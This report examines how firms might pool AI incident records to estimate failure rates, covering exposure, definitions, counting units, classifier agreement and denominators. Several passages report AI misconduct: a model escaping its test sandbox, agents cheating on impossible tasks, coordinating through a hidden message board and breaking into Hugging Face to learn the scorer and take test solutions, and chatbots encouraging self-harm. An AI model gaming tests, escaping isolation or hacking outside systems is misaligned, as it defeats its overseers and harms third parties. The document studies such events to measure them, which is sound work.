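# Pooling AI incident data across firms to estimate how often AI systems fail

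## What a base rate requires and what AI incident records contain

AI incident pooling is a proposal for companies that build or use AI systems to combine their records of harmful system behaviour in a shared database. Regulators, insurers and developers want such a database because it might show how often a given kind of system behaves in a given harmful way. For example, an insurer might cover a retailer's customer-service agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as issuing refunds). To set a premium, the insurer needs to know roughly how many refunds in a hundred thousand go badly wrong. Banks have shared records of their operational losses for a similar purpose for many years. AI companies have published many accounts of failures but very few figures on how often they happen.

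### From incidents to a base rate

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or broke a stated limit, as defined by the database that records it. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a permission check stops an agent from deleting a customer's files. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, measured in units such as tasks, conversations, hours of agent operation or miles. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure. A *base rate* is the incident rate for a defined class of systems and uses, which serves as the starting estimate for a new case in that class. For example, a hospital about to install an AI note-taker would start with the rate of false entries per thousand consultations at hospitals that already have one, then adjust for anything unusual about its own wards.

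Nobody observes all the incidents, however. Between an event and a database entry stands the *reporting probability*, the chance that an incident that happened is noticed, recorded and submitted. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, both start from the observation that a raw count mixes these quantities together. As a formula:

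**expected reports = exposure × true incident rate × reporting probability**

The product is only the expected count because the actual count varies by chance. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks in a year, fails harmfully once in every 10,000, and one failure in ten reaches a database. The database then gains about ten reports. The table shows three ways that number could double the following year.

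| | Tasks | True rate per 10,000 tasks | Incidents | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Use doubles | 2,000,000 | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Failures become twice as frequent | 1,000,000 | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Reporting becomes twice as likely | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

An outsider who sees only that reports rose from ten to twenty cannot tell these years apart, although a regulator should respond differently to each. Reports can even double while the system becomes safer, if use quadruples and the failure rate halves.

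Knowing the exposure helps, but it isn't enough to find the true rate. Twenty reports from two million tasks is one report per 100,000 tasks, which equals the true failure rate multiplied by the probability that a failure is reported. Because that probability cannot exceed one, the true rate is at least one per 100,000 tasks, leaving aside chance and false reports. In the example the true rate is ten times higher, but this can't be determined from the reports and the exposure.

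Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This number, the measure of exposure, rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that the number in which the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harmful conversations therefore increased by about two thirds, while their share of all such conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

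The levels in that estimate are not very reliable. They depend on OpenAI's statement that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a figure Mengesha and colleagues applied to every other chatbot. They also depend on OpenAI's scores for its models' answers in "challenging" conversations, which are presumably harder than average. The direction is somewhat more reliable, though not certain. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated their own uncertainties, 59% of the weight went to rising exposure with falling harm per conversation, 10% to both rising, and the remaining third or so to no clear answer.

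### The public databases

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public catalogue. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in 2018, following the example of industries such as aviation that systematically record their failures. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. The database covers both harms and near harms. Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in it in October 2025, and by 19 September 2026 the numbering had reached 1697.

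In one entry from that September, an AI note-taker falsely wrote in the medical record of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, that she had used psychedelic mushrooms. A hospital can learn from the entry that such an error is possible, but not how many consultations the same software transcribed without a mistake, because the database does not record exposure.

The growth of the database is therefore hard to interpret. Reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME*, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. All three factors in the formula could have contributed to this growth. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for entries on chatbots and self-harm and found two full matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025, although they estimate that harm per conversation was falling over that period.

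*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incident numbers that the database added between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous roundup (Atherton, 2026). Part of this 36% increase comes from a change in what was reported. More than a dozen of the new entries are from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around the country's election, turned to the local press, and worked backwards through older cases that foreign media had ignored. In the terms of the formula, this search raised the reporting probability for Kosovo from close to zero, so the count would have risen even if nothing about AI in Kosovo had changed. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred in a country, at a company or in a period. An entry created in 2026 may also concern an event from 2021. For incidents with self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues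 measured an average delay of 170 days before a report appeared.

Other researchers who reuse the data repeat the warning. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which runs a tracker that grades the severity of each incident in the database, asks readers on its *Harm Taxonomy* page to treat trends as indicative only, because reporting is voluntary and the sample is biased. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that listed companies disclose to investors, notes that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking firms. In its data, OpenAI had more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Both firms have huge numbers of users and the press follows them closely, so the ranking is very weak evidence of whose products fail more often per use.

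The largest public collection is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs with almost no human editing. It listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, all drawn from news coverage rather than submissions. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify the AI-related events as incidents, hazards or irrelevant, and add a summary, the country, the industry, the type of harm and its severity. The same document gives the yield as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD thinks the collection probably holds only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide, and it is developing an open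 submission process to supplement the news.

The total of 19,660 includes events that caused no harm. The OECD defines a *hazard* as any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, which is much broader than a near miss. The hazards dated 5 December 2026 include a speech by the head of the British intelligence service MI6 about the dangers of AI and an item that mentions Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. Yet the classifier labelled an attempted romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, even though bank staff and police stopped it before any money moved, and most safety engineers would call that a near miss. The monitor does have a denominator of sorts, since it plots incidents as a share of all AI news events, and the OECD points out that this share has fallen. But the share depends on what journalists write about, so a product launch that generates a thousand favourable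 articles would lower it without making any system safer.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is much smaller and documents causes more carefully. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of public source, including security advisories, court records, academic demonstrations and the press, and found 602 candidate events. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation, and labels for who or what acted, how the event came to light, and whether a real party suffered a consequence, but no field for how much the system was used.

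Kumar and colleagues' numbers also show why the share of records in such a catalogue that involve harm is not the risk of harm. Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. But it occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks observed in the wild and failures without an attacker, and in only 5 of the 285 records of vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. The 38% mostly reflects the mix of attacks, accidents and research findings in the catalogue. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, the share with real harm was 24%, and it rose to 31% when Kumar and colleagues removed every record whose first source was one prolific security researcher's website. They conclude that no count in their paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk or how well safeguards work, and they note that cases where safeguards hold are seldom reported.

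### What developers hold

Public catalogues cover hundreds of firms, and researchers anywhere can check the sources, but they lack detail about individual events. For 390 of the 487 cases in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources do not reveal what happened to the safeguards, and the field for the agent's access to tools is marked "unknown" in every case. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to find a cause: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, information about its tools, and the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while reasoning towards an action. Developers and deployers are the ones who can keep these records, and public databases seldom get them because submission is voluntary and the contents are sensitive.

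Developers also know how much people use their systems, which matters more for a base rate. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most types of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is a partial exception, since it measures how often users arrive in a dangerous state, not how often the chatbot then fails them.

Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in September, in the Axios article *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails or breaking out of test environments. Many of these incidents were not public, and the AI Incident Database has only about 1,700 numbered entries, which suggests a very low reporting probability. The comparison is loose, however, because most of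 the incidents caused no known real-world harm, some were failed attempts, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour.

Companies do have a denominator for these internal tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that accompanies the model's release and describes its testing) reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. This is an incident rate because it divides failures by opportunities. But Anthropic designed the tasks so that the model could not solve them without escaping, so multiplying 1.5% by the number of ordinary office tasks would not give a valid forecast. Internal data are also limited because each firm's figures describe only its own systems, under definitions and test conditions that it chose.

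Many companies avoid calling their records "incidents." *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) uses "incident analogues" for the user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws that serve some of the same functions inside a firm. McGregor attributes the avoidance to liability, since a written record of harm is useful to a plaintiff.

### Whether a pool with exposure exists

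A *pool* is a shared database to which several firms submit incidents, and ideally exposure, under common rules. It would combine the developers' detailed records and exposure data with the broad coverage of the public catalogues. It would also make rare failures easier to detect. Suppose a serious failure happens once in a million tasks and each of ten firms runs 500,000 tasks a year. Each firm expects 0.5 incidents a year, and has about a 61% chance of seeing none and concluding that its system is safe. Together the ten firms expect five incidents, and the chance that they all see none is under 1%. This calculation assumes that the ten systems fail at the same rate and that the firms define a serious failure the same way, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

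McGregor had hoped from the start for a federation in which companies and governments would each collect and share such data, but he wrote in June 2026 that it "has not materialized in the way we hoped". Leading developers do have a channel for warnings. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page, the exchange covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. For example, a member could pass on a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards). A single warning like this is useful without a denominator, and the Forum's description of the scheme includes neither incident counts nor amounts of use.

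Outsiders know little about how much members use the channel. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the channel is implemented and used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced a pilot with non-member companies and said the Forum intends to make the scheme compatible with incident-reporting channels as they emerge. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) published a brief that treats voluntary information sharing and formal incident reporting as separate activities, so a pool for measuring rates does not appear to be its next step.

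METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has come closer to a cross-company list of events. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 24 from public documents and 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Companies contributed the other two anonymously. The list does not include exposure data, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

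As of December 2026, no publicly known pool of incident data across firms records exposure for chatbots and software agents. New laws in the European Union and California require some developers to report the most serious incidents to authorities, but impose no duty to publish them. Self-driving cars are the exception. Every company that tests them on California's public roads must file collision reports with the state, which also has records of the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues could therefore use the cars as a rare case with a known denominator.

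## Deciding what counts as one incident

Firms that pool incident data have to agree on what counts as an incident before anyone can add up their figures. A collision involving a self-driving car is easy to recognise and count, but most failures of chatbots and software agents are not. If one firm submits every answer that contained wrong medical advice, and another submits only the answers that put someone in hospital, the first will look more dangerous even if its system is safer.

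### What the existing definitions include

The AI Incident Database counts any event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, a person, property or the environment (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The OECD defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of a list of harms.

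The AI Incident Database and the OECD differ most clearly on near misses. The database lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident because they nearly caused harm. Under the OECD's definition, the same behaviour would be a hazard. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the OECD monitor, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so counting both would give a total 58% higher than counting only incidents. A pool should probably collect near misses, since they are evidence of how often a single safeguard prevented harm, but it should label them separately.

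Neither definition sets a severity threshold. Without one, each firm will decide which failures are too trivial to submit. Bank consortia set theirs as a sum of money, which doesn't work well for a false entry in a medical record. The MIT tracker gives each incident 30 severity ratings, because it rates each kind of harm separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). These ratings are ordinal, meaning that a higher one indicates worse harm but not by any fixed amount, so adding them up makes little sense. A pool could still require firms to submit everything above a certain rating, provided that they all rate harm the same way.

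The organizers of a pool also have to decide whether to include failures during testing and internal use. The OECD's definition mentions development, while the AI Incident Database's does not. A pool limited to released products would have missed some of the most serious events of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during an internal test. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems in pre-deployment tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for its test, so, as with Anthropic's sandbox tests, the failure rate would be a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use. A pool should therefore keep test results separate.

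Both definitions include harm by people who misuse a working system, such as fraudsters who clone a voice. Rates are much harder to estimate for these cases. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, attackers don't announce themselves and most failed attacks go unreported. When they tried to estimate trends for AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the evidence was too weak to classify either. A developer can count the tasks its agent performed, but not how many users meant harm. It therefore makes sense to record misuse and malfunction separately, even if both belong in the pool.

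### Writing the definition as a question

Mengesha and colleagues propose making these choices explicit with a framework called SORT, short for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst fills in a template: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They modelled it on one that doctors use to frame questions about medical evidence. Their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations, described in the previous section, answers a question of this kind.

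The *subject* is whoever or whatever is at risk. In the chatbot question, it is conversations between US users and chatbots. Choosing users instead would change the rate. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each, and the chatbot fails in 100 of the 10,000 conversations. The failure rate is 1% of conversations, but if every failure affected a different person, it is 10% of people.

The *opportunity* is what exposes the subject to the harm. Here, the user has to be seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This condition excludes the far larger number of conversations about topics like recipes or homework, which would make the failure rate look tiny if counted. Subject and opportunity together define the exposure.

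The *risk event* is the harm to be counted. In this case, the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. No one has to be injured, which is one reason the estimates far exceeded the number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database, most of which involve a death, an injury or a safety test. A narrower risk event, such as a teenager's suicide with a chatbot's assistance, would have few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults, or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may be too narrow.

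The *timeframe* is the calendar year. For a pool, this should be the year the event happened, because reports can arrive long afterwards.

SORT does not specify which question a pool should ask. The same harm can raise several valid questions, and if two firms answer different ones, their figures cannot be combined. The pool's members would therefore have to agree on the exact wording of the question for each type of incident they want to measure.

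Firms would also have to agree on how to count repeated failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists this as an unsolved question. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the incident began or ended, and an editor could record one incident or one for each family.

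Existing databases count such cases inconsistently. The 12 entries that Mengesha and colleagues matched to their chatbot question for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries that summarised a wider pattern. The OECD monitor's software groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may instead count later coverage of an event as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries there for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

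### Counting the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in shows how much the choice of unit can change a rate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, using about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning that OpenAI provided. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both of which are AI safety organisations.

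On 8 July, OpenAI started tests that launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string of text. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but these ones discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the repository from which they installed software. About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

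According to OpenAI (2026), the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the repository software and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Axios reported that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into one account on each of four other services.

The table shows what a pool would record under different units. The exact number of agents launched is not public, so the rates are based on an assumed 30,000.

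| Unit | Count | Rate per 100,000 agents launched |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 1 | 3 |
| Root cause | 1 or more | 3 or more |
| Victim (Hugging Face and the four other services) | 5 | 17 |
| Agent that joined the attack | 700 | 2,333 |
| Agent that used the message board | 1,200 | 4,000 |

If the unit is the event, the pool gains one record whether seven agents took part or 700. Firms could also disagree about what the event includes. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that agents had been setting up such boards during training since May, and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. One firm might submit all this as a single event and another as three.

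Counting each agent separately gives a rate about 700 times higher than counting the episode once. That rate might help a developer who wants to know how readily its models join in with misconduct, but it is a poor guide to what one agent would do alone, because the agents influenced each other. According to Greenblatt, one agent found credentials for Hugging Face and later designed a malicious upload, and within hours hundreds of others were using the method. The 700 failures are far from independent, and treating them as if they were would understate how uncertain the rate is.

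Root causes are the most useful unit for preventing a recurrence, but investigators may not agree on what they are. In this case, the impossible tasks, the shared repository and the model's persistence could each be the root cause. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue its developer's intended aims) as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Many incidents never get this level of scrutiny. METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Counting root causes also distorts a rate over time. If one flaw leads to an incident every month for a year, the pool still contains one root cause, while the exposure grows from one month to twelve. The rate appears to fall by more than 90%, although the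 system fails as often as before.

An insurer that covers damage to third parties would care most about the number of victims, which depends on how far the investigation has progressed. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, named only Hugging Face as a victim, and the company added the four accounts a week later.

I think the best solution is to make each event one record that includes the numbers of agents and victims and a code linking it to other events with the same cause. Analysts can then calculate whichever rate a decision requires. The AI Incident Database has proposed something similar for repeated failures. It calls an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident.

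### How consistently people and models classify incidents

Even when firms agree on the unit, they may put the same incident in different categories. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, while an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

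Agreement can be high when the categories are few and the raters have inside information. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a written rulebook to sort 156 failures of a service that runs AI models into four root causes, then reclassified 31 of them to check the labels. Kappa was 0.89, although with so few cases the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.00.

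Classifying public reports is harder. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children, and two people independently coded a random 150 of them. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (how the system or its use went wrong). Agreement on flagging a plausible worst case, measured by kappa, was only 0.58. The coders disagreed most about whether a use was improper or malicious, and about whether a deployment had violated social norms or a regulation. Whether a use was malicious depends on intent, which is often unclear from a news article.

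Incident reports often lack information about causes. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), expert annotators examined 41 incidents and assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each. They marked about half of all their annotations as only "potential". If a pool required a single cause per incident, its members would often have to guess.

It is therefore better to record the cause and the harm in separate fields. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. Experts ranked prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) first, but it came twelfth in the incident data. Misinformation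 came second in the incident data but thirteenth in the expert ranking. Mixing causes and harms may help explain this discrepancy, because prompt injection is a cause that outsiders rarely see, whereas misinformation is an outcome that anyone can notice.

Language models seem to be at least as consistent as people at this work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort responses to incidents by organisations and others into 32 categories, with up to five per record. Two people labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers. The average kappa was 0.76 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them. But the two people chose exactly the same set of labels for only 27% of the records, and their kappa for the least reliable category was 0.17.

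Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct. A model that misapplies a definition will make the same mistake thousands of times. Tuning the prompt can also inflate the agreement figures. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), researchers used a language model to identify which work tasks each incident involved. The model's kappa against the researchers' consensus was 0.76, and it rose to 0.97 after they refined the prompt. They measured both scores on the same 100 incidents, so the model would probably do worse on new ones.

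### Why small errors matter for rare categories

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 incidents, and in 100 of them an agent deleted a customer's data. A classifier correctly labels 90 of the 100 as deletions. It also wrongly applies that label to 2% of the other 9,900 incidents, which adds 198. The pool now has 288 incidents labeled as deletions, almost three times the true number, and more than two thirds of those labels are wrong.

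The classifier labels 98% of the 10,000 incidents correctly, but kappa is only 0.46, because a classifier that never used the label would be right 99% of the time. The same error rates distort the count much less when the category is common. If 5,000 of the incidents were deletions, the classifier would report 4,600, which is 8% too few.

The errors also make changes look smaller than they are. If better safeguards halve the true number of deletions from 100 to 50 and the total number of incidents stays at 10,000, the classifier's count falls only from 288 to 244, or about 15%. The errors also distort comparisons between firms. Two firms with identical incidents would report 189 and 387 deletions if one mislabeled 1% of its other incidents as deletions and the other mislabeled 3%.

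A pool can correct for this if it knows the error rates. In the example, the corrected number is:

**(288 − 0.02 × 10,000) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 100**

The correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, however. Assuming a rate of 1% would give an estimate of 211 deletions. Experts need to check a sample of the labels to estimate the error rates, but a random sample of 300 would contain only about three true deletions. Popchanovska and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by drawing extra records from rare categories. A pool could do the same, as long as it then adjusts for the uneven sampling.

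### What banks learned from a common taxonomy

Banks have had a shared taxonomy for their operational losses for more than 20 years. The Basel II rules on bank capital sort these losses into seven types of event:

- fraud that involves the bank's own staff
- fraud by outsiders, called external fraud
- breaches of employment, health or safety rules
- failures to meet obligations to clients, and flaws in the design of products
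- damage to buildings and other property, for example in a natural disaster
- breakdowns of IT and other systems
- mistakes in processing transactions

Regulators in many countries adopted the same loss types, so a bank can file a loss under the same type wherever it operates and compare its record of external fraud, for example, with that of its peers.

In 2024, the European Banking Authority consulted on a replacement taxonomy with more detailed subcategories and extra labels such as third-party, model and environmental risk. Luke Carrivick, executive director of ORX, an association through which banks pool loss data, replied on behalf of its members. He welcomed an update of a taxonomy "now over 20 years old" and wanted one fit for the coming decades, but most of his letter is about how a revision could go wrong.

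Carrivick's main example is IT failures. Basel II puts them all in the category "business disruption and system failures". The proposal would have moved those related to managing transactions to "execution, delivery and process management". Suppose banks have 100 IT failures a year, and 40 of them affect transactions. After the change, the old category would include only 60, an apparent fall of 40%, even though systems failed just as often. Carrivick warned that this would give a false impression of continuity, because the top-level categories would keep their names while their contents changed.

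Banks could repair the series by reclassifying their old losses, but 70% of ORX's members thought that reclassifying even three years of losses would take disproportionate effort. Staff would have to review many records by hand, and the accuracy of the results would be doubtful. Members also objected to categories that depend on intent. Of the respondents the authority regulates, 76% did not distinguish accidental from intentional breaches of sanctions and money-laundering rules, and some said they very rarely had the information to do so. Carrivick argued that very fine categories can give a false sense of accuracy when firms apply them differently, and recommended extensive guidance, worked examples and a pilot test.

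An AI pool will probably have to revise its taxonomy much sooner than banks did, because new kinds of systems keep appearing. But reclassifying incidents now takes little work. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,893 records, and a pool could do the same with its whole history whenever the categories change, provided it has kept a factual description of each incident and not just its category. It should also classify at least one year of incidents under both the old and the new scheme, so that analysts can see how much of any jump in the figures comes from the revision. Changing the classifier can also cause a jump, even if the taxonomy stays the same.

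### The minimum record

The MIT tracker already has fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties, the year, the severity of harm, the confidence of the classification and any missing information, as *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* describes. A pool that wants to calculate rates could start from these, and would need at least the following:

| Field | Purpose |
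|---|---|
| Event code, and a code for any shared cause | Links repeated failures without merging them |
| Dates when the event began, ended and came to light | Places the event in the right period and reveals reporting delays |
| Developer, deployer, system and version | Identifies the class of system |
| Testing, internal use or deployment, and which safeguards were on | Keeps test results apart from ordinary use |
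| Type of task or conversation | Matches the incident to the right exposure |
| Harm, broken limit or near miss | Allows analysts to include or exclude near misses |
| Type and severity of harm | Shows whether the incident meets the reporting threshold |
| Causes, each marked as known or suspected | Avoids forcing members to guess |
| Malfunction, misuse or unknown | Separates failures that need different denominators |
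| Numbers of agents and victims | Allows rates in other units |
| Short factual description | Makes later reclassification possible |
| Taxonomy version, and the person or model that classified the incident | Helps to explain sudden changes in the counts |

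## Choosing the denominator

Once the members of a pool agree on what counts as an incident, they have to decide what to divide the number of incidents by. Suppose two firms each report 30 harmful failures of their agents in a year. In the table, an agent-hour is one agent running for one hour.

| | Firm X | Firm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks | 10 million | 30 million |
| Agent-hours | 2 million | 1 million |
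| Incidents per million tasks | 3 | 1 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 15 | 30 |

Firm X looks three times as dangerous as Firm Y per task but half as dangerous per hour. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because X's tasks average 12 minutes and Y's average two.

More detailed data might settle the question. Suppose half of X's tasks last two minutes, like Y's, and the other half last 22 minutes. If five of X's incidents happened during the short tasks, X has one incident per million short tasks, the same rate as Y. The two firms are equally reliable at comparable work, and X's overall rate per task is higher only because it also takes on long tasks, which have five incidents per million. Nobody could work this out from the yearly totals alone.

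### What makes a good exposure measure

A good exposure measure counts the occasions when the failure could happen. An agent can wrongly delete a customer's files only when it issues a command that deletes something. Suppose it issues a million commands, of which 1,000 are deletions, and gets five deletions wrong. Its failure rate is five per million commands, or one in 200 deletions. The second figure is far more useful to a customer deciding whether to let the agent delete files.

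A narrow measure, such as incidents per deletion, can hide an improvement. If a firm tightens an agent's permissions so that it issues 400 deletions instead of 1,000 for the same amount of work, and gets two wrong instead of five, the rate per deletion is still one in 200, although incidents have fallen by 60%. The rate per task would also fall by 60%. A pool therefore needs at least one broad measure as well as the narrow ones.

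Every firm also has to log the measure in the same way. This is difficult with tasks, because one firm may count planning and booking a trip as one task and another may count it as five. The pool's rules would have to state when a task begins and ends. Firms should also start logging early. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns that exposure data may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the beginning.

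The denominator must cover the same activities as the incident reports, a rule that the banks' association ORX also applies. If a firm reports 20 incidents among its business customers, whose agents performed 2 million tasks, the rate is 10 per million tasks. If the firm instead submits its total of 10 million tasks, most of them for consumers whose incidents it does not report, the rate appears to be 2 per million.

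### What each measure hides

The table compares seven candidates for a pool of chatbots and agents.

| Measure | What one unit is | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | One run of a model that produces an output | Whether anyone saw or acted on the output |
| Conversation | One exchange between a user and a chatbot | Length, since one question and a thousand messages count equally |
| User | One person active in a week or month | How much each person uses the system |
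| Task | One job given to an agent | Length and difficulty |
| Agent-hour | One agent running for an hour | How much the agent does in that time, and how much of it is waiting |
| Tool call | One use of an outside program, such as sending an email | The difference between reading a file and deleting it, and any harm done through words alone |
| Money handled | One dollar that an agent pays, refunds or trades | Harm that is not financial, and whether the total consists of many small payments or a few large ones |

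Some of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a developer redesigns an agent so that each task takes twice as many inferences, the failure rate per inference halves even though customers suffer just as many failures. If the agent becomes twice as fast and fails equally often per task, its failure rate per hour doubles. The rate per token, the fragment of text that models process, can also change in this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models can use orders of magnitude more tokens for marginal gains in performance, while more efficient models use fewer.

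Conversations are a natural unit for chatbots, but their length can matter a great deal. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the suicides reported in the press often followed thousands of messages, and that models differ in how much their behaviour deteriorates over a long conversation. A pool could therefore report short and long conversations separately.

For most agents, the best compromise is probably to use the number of tasks as the main denominator and also collect agent-hours and counts of a few risky tool calls, such as payments and deletions. Firms should break all of these down by type of task. For agents that make payments, an insurer could add the amount of money handled. Analysts could then check whether firms rank the same under each denominator and, if they don't, look for the reason.

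### Three denominators in medicine

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, examines the choice of denominator for hospitals, where AI systems already influence diagnosis, triage and treatment. The finest unit he considers is the model inference, which includes every risk score or warning a system generates. Counting inferences captures all of the system's activity, but a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician sees. Current records also make it very hard to trace a patient's injury to a particular output.

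A coarser unit is the AI-assisted decision, in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it. This counts the moments when AI shapes care. Most electronic health records do not flag such decisions, but better logging could. The coarsest unit is the patient encounter in which any AI system is active. Hospitals could estimate the number of these encounters most easily from existing data, but this unit gives the same weight to a system that had a trivial role and one that largely determined the central judgment.

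Suppose a hospital records 20 harmful events in a year with 50,000 encounters, 100,000 AI-assisted decisions and 10 million inferences. The rate is 400 per million encounters, 200 per million decisions or 2 per million inferences. If the hospital then installs software that doubles the number of inferences by producing scores nobody reads, the rate per inference halves even though patients are no safer.

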